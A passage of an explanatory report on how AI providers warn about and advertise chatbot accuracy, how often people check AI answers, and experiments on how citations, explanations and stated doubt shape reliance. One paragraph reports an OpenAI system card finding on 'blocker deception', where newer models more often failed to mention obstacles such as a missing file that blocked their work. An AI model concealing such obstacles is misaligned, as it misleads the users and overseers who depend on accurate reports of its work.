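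The contrast with Nadella's remarks is less damning than it looks, because the consumer terms do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and the company's other office programs, unless a particular app says so. Microsoft had separate terms for its business products, so it was not asking firms to pay for something it described to them as a toy. The consumer terms are still odd on their own. In them, Microsoft tells people to check what Copilot gives them "before you make decisions or act", which makes sense only if it expects them to use Copilot to make decisions. It also sets rules for shopping through Copilot and for having it carry out tasks.

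The sentence was still in force when Microsoft promised to change it, and the spokesperson gave no date for the change. Microsoft (2026) has since revised its general Services Agreement, which also applies to Copilot, effective 30 September. That revision alone would not remove the sentence, because the Copilot terms override the agreement where the two conflict. Users can tell which version of the Copilot terms applies to them from the effective date at the top.

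Removing the phrase would make little legal difference, because Microsoft also gives no warranty about Copilot and has individual users agree to cover its losses from claims arising from their use. OpenAI asks only businesses to cover such losses.

### The line on the screen

Hardly anyone reads terms of use, so providers repeat the warning where people will see it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all displayed a short notice near the message box that the system can make mistakes and that users should double-check. ChatGPT's 2023 notice was longer and more specific than the later version, warning of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", a phrase that OpenAI still uses in its terms.

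Unlike the contract, a notice like this reaches the right person at the right moment. But the same notice appears under an answer about the capital of France and one about the deposit limit, so it can't help the tenant decide which to check. It contains no promise about reliability, and she can learn from it only that p, the chance of an error, is above zero. A daily forecast that rain is possible would never be wrong, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Whether such notices make people check more is a separate question.

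### Fewer errors than what?

Providers give reliability figures in launch announcements. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model for ChatGPT on 5 May 2026. In the company's own tests, the model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on "high-stakes" prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on hard conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

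Three months later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the replacements, an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for free users. On financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were about 68 percent less common with Sol, and about 62 percent with Luna, than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

A relative figure like this is useful only with a baseline. A 68 percent cut takes an error rate of 10 percent down to 3.2 percent, and one of 1 percent down to 0.32 percent. In the earlier example with 200 at stake, the tenant should check whenever the error rate is above 1.25 percent. If the rate started at 10 percent, she should check both before and after the improvement. If it started at 1 percent, she could skip the check both times. The announcement would give her a reason to stop checking only if the old rate was between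 1.25 and about 3.9 percent.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on which predecessor the new model is compared with. Aigazine reported absolute rates from OpenAI's tests of some earlier models, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Responses contained at least one major error 7.3 percent of the time with GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8 percent with GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8 percent with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, GPT-5.2's error rate was 34 percent lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21 percent lower than GPT-5's.

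It is tempting to chain the two announcements of 2026. If errors fell by 52.5 percent and then by 68 percent, 0.475 × 0.32 leaves about 15 percent of them, a cut of 85 percent in three months. The sum is wrong because the May figure counts false claims and the August figure counts responses that contain at least one. If a response makes n claims, each false with probability e and independently of the others, the chance that it contains an error is

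1 − (1 − e)ⁿ,

so it depends on how long the answer is as well as on how accurate each claim is.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of the model, states that the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because it made more claims in each. The 23 percent presumably means fewer false claims, since a model that was already right 82 percent of the time could not become 23 percent more likely to be right. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old model made 10 claims per answer and got 2 percent of them wrong, so that about 18.3 percent of its answers contained an error. If the new model gets 1.54 percent of its claims wrong but makes 12 or 13 per answer, about 17 to 18 percent of its answers still contain an error.

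The effect can also make a model look more reliable than it is. OpenAI designed the August update to give more focused answers, and a shorter answer has fewer claims that could be wrong. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, Sol's replies averaged 1,514 characters, about 21 percent fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. If the number of claims fell in the same proportion and nothing else changed, responses with errors would fall by at most 21 percent. Brevity therefore can't explain most of a 68 percent cut, and Sol's replies were slightly longer on the version of the test for clinicians. Still, neither of OpenAI's measures would detect that a more focused answer had left out a deadline, and omissions were the largest group of failures that Saturn found in financial advice.

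The figures are also hard to chain because the August baseline may not be quite the model that OpenAI announced in May. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and it notes in the August report that its numbers for earlier models come from their latest versions.

The system cards disclose more than the announcements. In both OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August report, the company says that it chose prompts most likely to make a model hallucinate, and that the results "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how often errors occur in ordinary use. It used three sets of prompts: one typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, one from conversations that users had flagged, and the high-stakes set. Sol cut error rates by roughly 60 percent on all three. Luna cut them by over 60 percent on the high-stakes prompts but only by about 30 percent on the other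 two. The announcement reports Luna's 62 percent reduction and omits the 30 percent figure, although the fact-heavy set is probably closer to what most free users ask.

A language model with web access did the grading. If it misses the same share of every model's errors, the relative reduction is still accurate. But a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the grader catches 80 percent of the old model's errors and 60 percent of the new one's. If the true error rate fell from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent, the measured rate would fall from 8 percent to 2.6 percent, and OpenAI would report a 68 percent reduction when the real one was 57 percent. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test to check this, because the evaluation is internal and some of the prompts come from users' conversations.

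OpenAI has a method, which it calls experimental, for estimating what happens in ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with personal details removed, had the new model write the last reply again, and estimated that about 0.056 percent of the model's turns might break the harassment policy. The nearest equivalent for truthfulness is a category called "fabricated facts", where GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details produced false alarms, which is plausible, and promised to investigate. An estimate of this kind, split by subject, would help the tenant more than any of the percentages in the announcements.

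Newer claims follow the same pattern. Rakt (2026), in the headline of *GPT-6 Sol vient de sortir*, claims that the September model makes half as many errors at half the price, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* has a heading for factuality among the improvements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, has no such heading in its contents list. A version of GPT-6.2 Sol reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations later that month. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, lists gains in image understanding, following instructions and web research. The 68 percent figure from August therefore describes an older generation of models. Outside testers have about three months to examine any such claim before the next model arrives.

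### Rules for how a model should answer

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should behave, which they use in training. These documents are written for the models as much as for the public, and they contain the most detailed account of what the companies consider a reliable answer.

Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI still cited in August 2026, a model should express uncertainty whenever that would, or should, affect what the user does, and do so more explicitly when a mistake would have serious consequences. The Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to adopt the same ordering.

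The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter, and to give the same facts however the user phrases the question. A tenant who asks "it's fourteen days, isn't it?" should get the same number as one who asks how many days it is. On contested matters, the model should help people reach their own decisions without steering them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, even where the evidence contradicts the position of an official body. Claude should also volunteer information the user would want, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all the same way could have an outsized effect on society.

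In its constitution, Anthropic accepts that people might depend on an AI system for things they cannot verify, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, provided that the system is reliable and their trust responds to whether it is. These conditions are close to the ones philosophers set for deferring to an authority. This position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, in which it tells users to confirm output independently before relying on it, since people don't normally do that with an encyclopaedia.

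Outsiders can test whether models follow such rules, and the results so far are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had high hallucination rates in the Artificial Analysis test, even though they were instructed to answer only if confident. This is poor calibration by either company's standard, though not necessarily dishonesty, because a model can be sincerely confident and wrong. OpenAI also runs its own tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and the company conceded at the launch that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work.

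Neither document is a contract. The companies can rewrite them at any time, and both admit that their models do not yet fully follow them. Publishing them still has a downside for the provider. When someone acts on a confident wrong answer, the terms of use make it the user's fault for not checking, but the same answer is the worst outcome on the list in OpenAI's Model Spec.

### Do the claims contradict the warnings?

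A provider can advertise its product's accuracy and tell the same people not to rely on it without contradicting itself. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's audience at a billion people a week. If each of them asked one question of a kind on which the error rate had fallen from 10 percent to 3.2 percent, the number of people with a wrong answer would fall from 100 million to 32 million. The announcement would be true, but 32 million people a week would still need the warning, because they couldn't tell from the average error rate that their own answers were wrong.

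In OpenAI's showcase for GPT-5.5 Instant, a student uploads a worked solution to √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks okay. The model first replies that it is correct, and a student who stopped reading there would have handed in the wrong answer. Several lines later, the model tries the student's answer, x = 3, finds that √10 does not equal 2, traces the mistake in the algebra and gets the right solution, (3 + √33)/2. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and it is one, because the older model also noticed the mismatch but wrongly concluded that the equation had no real solution.

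This defence covers error rates, but the companies also make claims about what their products are for. OpenAI reports gains on medical, legal and financial prompts, though its terms tell users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice in those fields. In August it wrote that people turn to ChatGPT for "advice, and complex decisions", and that the update would let more of them "get help when they need it". For someone unsure whether to check an answer, a 68 percent cut in errors on medical, legal and financial questions is mostly a reason not to. OpenAI could fairly respond that better answers also help careful users, since someone who always checks will waste less time on false leads and a patient may bring better questions to the doctor.

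The warning also doesn't reflect the improvement. OpenAI's terms took effect in January, before either announcement, and the sentence about a sole source of truth would read the same whether the error rate was 10 percent or 0.1 percent. It specifies who bears the risk but not how large the risk is.

Microsoft's line, "For entertainment purposes only," had a different problem because it described the assistant's purpose. Whatever the error rate, it contradicted the fact that Microsoft also offered the assistant for shopping and running errands. The more common warning, "It can make mistakes," stays true however good a system becomes, and no provider has had to take it back.

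## How people use AI answers and how often they check them

Most providers make users responsible for checking answers. There is good evidence on how many people ask chatbots for information, but much less on how often they check the replies. A company can count the questions people type, but it can't count checks that happen on another website, in a phone call or in someone's head.

### What people ask for

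The largest record of chatbot use comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study by economists and OpenAI staff, used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. The share of messages classified as "Seeking Information" rose from 14 percent in July 2024 to 24 percent in July 2025. Total use grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, from 451 million messages a day to 2.6 billion, so requests for information grew about tenfold, to roughly 630 million a day.

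Seeking information here means asking for facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A request for a training plan to suit one runner counts as "Practical Guidance", which makes up another 29 percent of messages. The tenant's question about how long a landlord may keep a deposit belongs in the first group. Asking what she should do to get hers back probably belongs in the second, but a wrong time limit would spoil that answer too, so the 24 percent understates how often a factual error could matter. In a broader classification, 49 percent of messages were "Asking", meaning the user wanted information or advice to be better informed or to make a better decision.

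Neither classification separates search tasks from verification tasks, so "What is the limit?" and "Is it true that the limit is fourteen days?" would both count as asking. The sample also leaves out deleted conversations and people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, who may well ask about the most sensitive subjects.

OpenAI's newer *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists information-seeking among the leading uses of ChatGPT, along with practical guidance and writing. At work, people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task as they are outside work, where asking is still the largest category.

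### Chatbots as a source of news

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, draws on international survey data and reports that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call AI their main source of news. But weekly use stayed at 4 percent in the United Kingdom and 6 percent in the United States, according to Press Gazette.

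Such figures depend on how the question is worded. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a randomly recruited panel how often they got news from chatbots. Nine percent said often or sometimes, 16 percent said rarely and 75 percent said never. Between 2 and 25 percent of Americans get news from chatbots, depending on how often someone must do so to be counted.

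The Reuters Institute also asked users what they do with chatbots. The most common answer, at 42 percent, was asking follow-up questions about the news. About a third get the latest news from chatbots, and a third ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. Asked why they use chatbots for news, 42 percent said they wanted more depth or explanation, 39 percent said it was faster, and 35 percent liked the sense that they could get an answer to any question, though a model that answers every question must sometimes guess.

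Among chatbot users, 44 percent trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or using them may build trust, and a single survey cannot establish which.

The Institute then asked people who use chatbots for news how often they click through to the original sources. Those who said "always" or "often" made up 4 percent of everyone surveyed in 27 countries, compared with 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media. But roughly 91 percent of those surveyed don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the share is about 4 in 9, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network quotes the report's own figure as 42 percent. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4 percent beside the 44 percent of users who trust AI news, as if both were shares of users, which makes clicking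 through look about ten times rarer than people say it is.

Chatbot users seem to click through much more in some countries than in others. In South Korea, 14 percent of respondents use chatbots for news and 8 percent regularly click through, so more than half of users do. In Britain the figures are 4 percent and 1 percent, which suggests about a quarter of users do, though with numbers this small, rounding could change that share a lot.

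People also click through for reasons other than checking. Of the chatbot users who click, 51 percent say they want more detail. They are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source, so doubt plays a part. These answers are self-reported, and the Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good.

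### What people click

The best-known evidence from observed behaviour concerns Google Search, which since 2024 has placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 percent of which produced a summary.

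People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits, although 88 percent of summaries cited at least three sources. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one. Pew counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, so switching to a notes app to write down the answer could count as ending the session.

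Pew ran its panel's March searches again in April, recording whether a summary appeared and which three links it showed first, so it did not see the same pages the panel had seen. Some people will have seen a summary in March where Pew found none in April, or the reverse. If those errors were random, they mixed the two groups and made the measured gap in clicks smaller than the real one. The 1 percent figure is also probably a little low, because Pew could not match a click on a fourth source or on a link that had changed by April, though even three times as many clicks would be very few.

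A bigger difficulty is that Google doesn't show summaries at random. They appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, but only 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants its website and will click on it regardless of what Google puts above it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and the gap remained. For a short query that was not a question, the odds of a click were about half as high when there was a summary.

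The gap was smaller for longer queries. For a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb, the coefficients published by Chapekis and colleagues imply that the odds of a click were only about a fifth lower with a summary. That estimate is imprecise, but such searches most resemble questions to a chatbot and are the most likely to produce a summary. The fall from 15 percent to 8 percent may therefore overstate how much a summary reduces clicks for a search like the tenant's.

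Thubron reports in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that Google has long maintained that AI Overviews don't take clicks away from websites, but rejects the claim. In Google's favour, Pew's study was observational, and Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish cause. Later work makes Google's position harder to defend. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of visits to Wikipedia, describes a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users in which Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results and increased the number of searches that ended without a click. Google could still be right about total traffic if the summaries lead people to search more, because clicks per search don't measure how often people search.

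### Why a missing click doesn't show belief

On search pages without a summary, 85 percent of visits led to no click on a result. The lack of a click on the summary's sources in 99 percent of cases therefore doesn't show that people believed the summary without checking it. If the two kinds of search were otherwise alike, the summary would account for about 6 lost clicks in every 100 visits, since people click a result in 15 of every 100 visits without a summary and click something in 9 of every 100 with one.

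A person who doesn't click may have believed the AI summary, doubted it and searched again, or scrolled past it. A tenant who reads a number in the summary and sees the same number in the extract from a government page just below has made a reasonable check without opening anything. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension that records the contents of result pages during laboratory studies, because people can read and use information there without clicking.

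*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which summaries moved readers' opinions towards the position the summary took. Clicks don't measure that influence well, but they do show that few people check whether a cited source supports the summary, which requires opening the page or at least reading an extract.

### When people decide to check

Watching people use chatbots can show some of what click records miss. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews that the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) held in October 2025 with 53 people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. The interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. CNTI says in *About This Study* that it chose this method because people's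 own accounts of their information habits are unreliable.

The interviewees rarely opened the sources that a chatbot cited. Most took links as a sign of accuracy and assumed that the answer matched them. They did check when an answer contradicted what they already thought or when a lot depended on it. One American moved between ChatGPT, Gemini and law firms' pages to work out their rights if immigration agents were active nearby. Some Indian interviewees asked a chatbot what a visa application required, then went to the official website to confirm the steps and apply. Another interviewee called chatbots "an 80/20 source", good for most of the information at a fraction of the effort but not safe to rely on for the rest.

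A smaller study at Northwestern University had similar results. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, although they knew the answers were imperfect. They used chatbots for an introduction to a subject and relied on established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories. They also scanned citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. Some reasoned that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it, which they called "a transitive property", but this is true only if the answer reports CNN correctly.

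These habits are closer to the rule for when to check than the click figures might suggest. High stakes raise L, the loss from acting on an error, and a surprising answer raises p, the chance that there is one. But surprise doesn't reveal every error. In the earlier example, where the source is right 90 percent of the time and the tenant 70 percent, the source makes 10 errors in 100 yes-or-no questions. Seven of them contradict the tenant's own opinion and three agree with it. If she checks only when she disagrees, she checks 34 answers and can catch at most seven of the ten errors. She also has no opinion on many questions, so a wrong number of days, for example, will not surprise her.

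People don't always check AI answers, even when money is at stake. Two of the Indian interviewees asked for forecasts of Bitcoin's price and traded on them immediately. Another had lost money by following a chatbot's advice and still asked for predictions about shares, though with much more suspicion. Several interviewees received outdated information, such as last year's sports schedule, but none of the 53 said such problems would stop them from using chatbots.

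Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues deliberately don't estimate how common these behaviors are, because they chose their interviewees for variety. People may also be more careful than usual when a researcher is watching, which would mean they normally check even less. The Northwestern finding about high-stakes stories relies on participants' own accounts, which are weaker evidence than the screen recordings of people visiting official sites.

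### Why surveys of checking disagree

Direct survey questions about checking AI answers appear to produce very different results, mostly because the reported figures are percentages of different things. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) covers 1,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, about four-fifths of them chatbot users. Of the users, 29.9 percent said they regularly check answers, 34.6 percent only sometimes, and 35.5 percent rarely or never.

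| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google pages with a summary that led to a click on a source cited in it | 1% |
| Reuters Institute | All respondents, users or not, who say they always or often click through from a chatbot to news sources | 4% |
| F-Secure | Chatbot users who say they regularly check answers | 29.9% |
| GIJN, quoting the Digital News Report | People using chatbots for news who say they always or often click through | 42% |

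Some of the gap is probably exaggeration. If "often" means at least half the time, and the 42 percent who say they always or often click through use chatbots about as much as other users, their answers imply a click in at least 21 percent of uses. Pew observed a much lower rate, and CNTI's interviewees, who follow the news fairly closely, rarely clicked. But choosing to ask a chatbot about the news is different from finding a summary on top of search results. None of these studies compared what the same people said with what they did, so there is no good estimate of how much people overstate their checking.

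F-Secure's results also show how much wording matters within a single survey. About 70 percent of users said they check answers only sometimes, rarely or never, yet just 30.9 percent said they had ever relied on an answer without checking it. Anyone in the first group who used an answer they hadn't checked also belongs in the second. People seem more willing to admit that they don't check much than to say they "relied" on something unchecked.

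The company sells security software, so it gains if people think chatbots are risky. It does not say how it recruited its respondents. It describes its main figure inconsistently, once as being about answers in general and once about answers that sound confident. It also claims that people check no more on sensitive subjects than on casual ones, but its published figures compare different kinds of user, not how the same user treats different subjects. CNTI's observations are better evidence on that point, despite the small sample.

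The most common reason people in the survey gave for not checking AI answers was that they had no reliable source to check against (37.5 percent), followed by the answer already seeming good enough (34.4 percent). Only 19.2 percent said that checking takes too long. Of those who do check, 76.8 percent search online, where an AI summary may now be the first thing they see, and one in five ask the same chatbot again.

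Pew's random sample gives the safest estimate of how many people in the United States use chatbots, and the Reuters Institute has by far the widest international coverage. Self-reported rates of checking are better treated as upper limits. Surveys are more trustworthy on differences between groups, since people in both groups have similar reasons to overstate how often they check. In F-Secure's data, 41.4 percent of people who use chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never check the answers, compared with 25.8 percent of those who use them for only a few. Wide use may make people complacent, or people who don't check may find more uses for a chatbot. F-Secure says it cannot tell which.

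### The duty to evaluate

OpenAI's terms make users responsible for evaluating output, and most users accept that duty, though fewer follow it. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5 percent said that checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility, but 20.8 percent said they had shared something before verifying it.

Checking every AI answer would take an impractical amount of time. If a check takes two minutes, checking the answers to all of the about 630 million requests for information that people sent each day in mid-2025 would have taken 21 million hours a day. Much of that time would have gone to idle questions where an error would have done no harm.

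The duty to check is more reasonable for answers that people act on, and for those answers, why people don't check matters more than how often they check on average. The tenant can compare her answer with a government page. But more than a third of F-Secure's respondents said they had no reliable source to compare answers with, and someone in that position can comply with the terms only by not using the answer.

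## How citations, warnings and expressed doubt change reliance

People decide whether to check an answer partly by how it looks, which the provider controls. The provider can add links, reasons, expressions of doubt or warnings, or make the chatbot friendlier. Researchers have tested all of these in experiments where they knew which answers were wrong, so they could measure whether people accepted the wrong ones, which click counts don't show.

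It is easy to stop people accepting wrong answers. A chatbot that insulted its users would probably manage it, but they would reject its right answers too. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure it by having people answer a question alone, see an AI system's advice and answer again. They set aside the cases where the advice matches the first answer, and for the rest they calculate

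appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

Someone with a ratio of 1 follows good and bad advice equally often. A higher ratio means they follow good advice more often than bad, but an increase in the ratio can still leave people worse off. Suppose a warning cuts the share of good advice that people follow from 80 to 60 percent, and the share of bad advice from 60 to 40 percent. The ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5. If the system is right on 90 questions out of 100, people reject 18 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. The warning helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

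### Explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

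*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, few of which they could solve themselves. Again, half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, the model's *reasoning trace* (the working it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, or arguments for and against the answer.

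The first four rows of the table come from Kim and colleagues and the other five from Palod and colleagues.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question: answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Factual question: explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Factual question: links | 73% | 68% |
| Factual question: explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Exam problem: answer only | 60% | 54% |
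| Exam problem: one-sided explanation | 74% | 58% |
| Exam problem: reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Exam problem: summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Exam problem: arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

When Theta gave answers without explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suspect that people who don't know a subject judge an explanation by superficial features such as how fluently it reads. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't test it by varying fluency.

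Even an explanation that contradicts itself persuades most people. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers 83 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70 percent of the time when it wasn't.

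In the exam experiment, participants also rated whether what they saw helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer. They said it did for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations and about 57 percent of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so those explanations could not show how the first model had reached its answers. A provider that chose its format by asking users what they found helpful would choose the one with which participants accepted wrong answers most often.

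Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because the summary of the trace did the same by a smaller margin, and people who saw the full trace judged just as accurately overall. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

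### Citations

Links did better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. On their own, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When the AI system also gave an explanation, most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one on all four questions where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them and about 20 percent for those who had none. People chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be that careful people both click more and answer better.

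When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links also raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. People can't use missing sources as a reason for doubt once every answer comes with links. But people who ignored the links did no worse than people who had none, so the added confidence doesn't seem to have caused extra mistakes in this experiment. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't take for granted.

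The best format depends on how often the system is right. When Theta was right half the time, links alone gave people the highest accuracy, about 53 percent. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 percent of the time, links with an explanation would give 74 percent, an explanation alone 72 and links alone 69. The order changes because far more of the answers would be right, so accepting right answers would matter more than rejecting wrong ones. All three scores are below the 90 percent people would get by accepting every answer.

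In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the sources much easier to open. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open each of the two documents behind a verdict with one click, in the same window. This time 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in either experiment in the table.

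Warren and colleagues expected the type of explanation to affect reliance. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and a third saw neither. The differences in reliance between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Explanations did replace some reading, since 83 percent of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent of the other two groups. But this did not measurably increase overreliance, perhaps because people could go to the documents when an explanation looked wrong. Sun (2026) reprints the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, alongside work on other kinds of explanation, and argues that no single kind suits every task.

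The comparison with Theta isn't entirely fair. Participants who didn't use a verdict could choose to "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Warren and colleagues had also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, and had removed the names of the sources. They then tried to guess which documents to trust, and some participants gave more credit to those with statistics.

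In an early version of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked testers whether each claim was true. The testers turned this verification task into a search task without being told to, reading the documents and largely ignoring the AI system. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to make people pay attention to the system.

### Expressed doubt and longer answers

Expressed doubt helps only if the model expresses it about answers that are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and whether that information reaches people. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were correct, and compared their estimates with the models' *internal confidence*,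 a probability calculated inside the model that users don't normally see.

When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Most of the useful information about errors in the models' internal confidence therefore did not reach readers. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

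Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence fell when an answer began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". It also rose when explanations were longer, although the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words and the short ones 34.

One remedy is to make the model's wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence. In these cases, people were much better at judging which answers were likely to be right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model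 were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions.

The rule for when to check explains this result. A well-placed hedge helps the tenant estimate p, the chance that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't change d, the chance that a check will find the error. These participants had no sources, so d was close to zero. The tenant has a government page to check, so the same hedge would be very useful to her.

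People also respond to stated confidence that is unrelated to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 63 percent of the verdicts the system gave with high certainty and 47 percent of those it gave with low certainty. Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common with right verdicts than with wrong ones, so following it did not help participants. If a provider displayed confidence figures from a badly calibrated model, they would influence which answers users relied on without helping them choose the right ones.

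According to Warren and colleagues, hedges like "I'm not sure but..." reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment with medical questions. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that people with an AI system in that experiment checked less and answered less accurately than people without one, even though both groups could search the web.

### A warm tone

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, with help from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and was wrong half the time. One group used a neutral version of the chatbot, while the other got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

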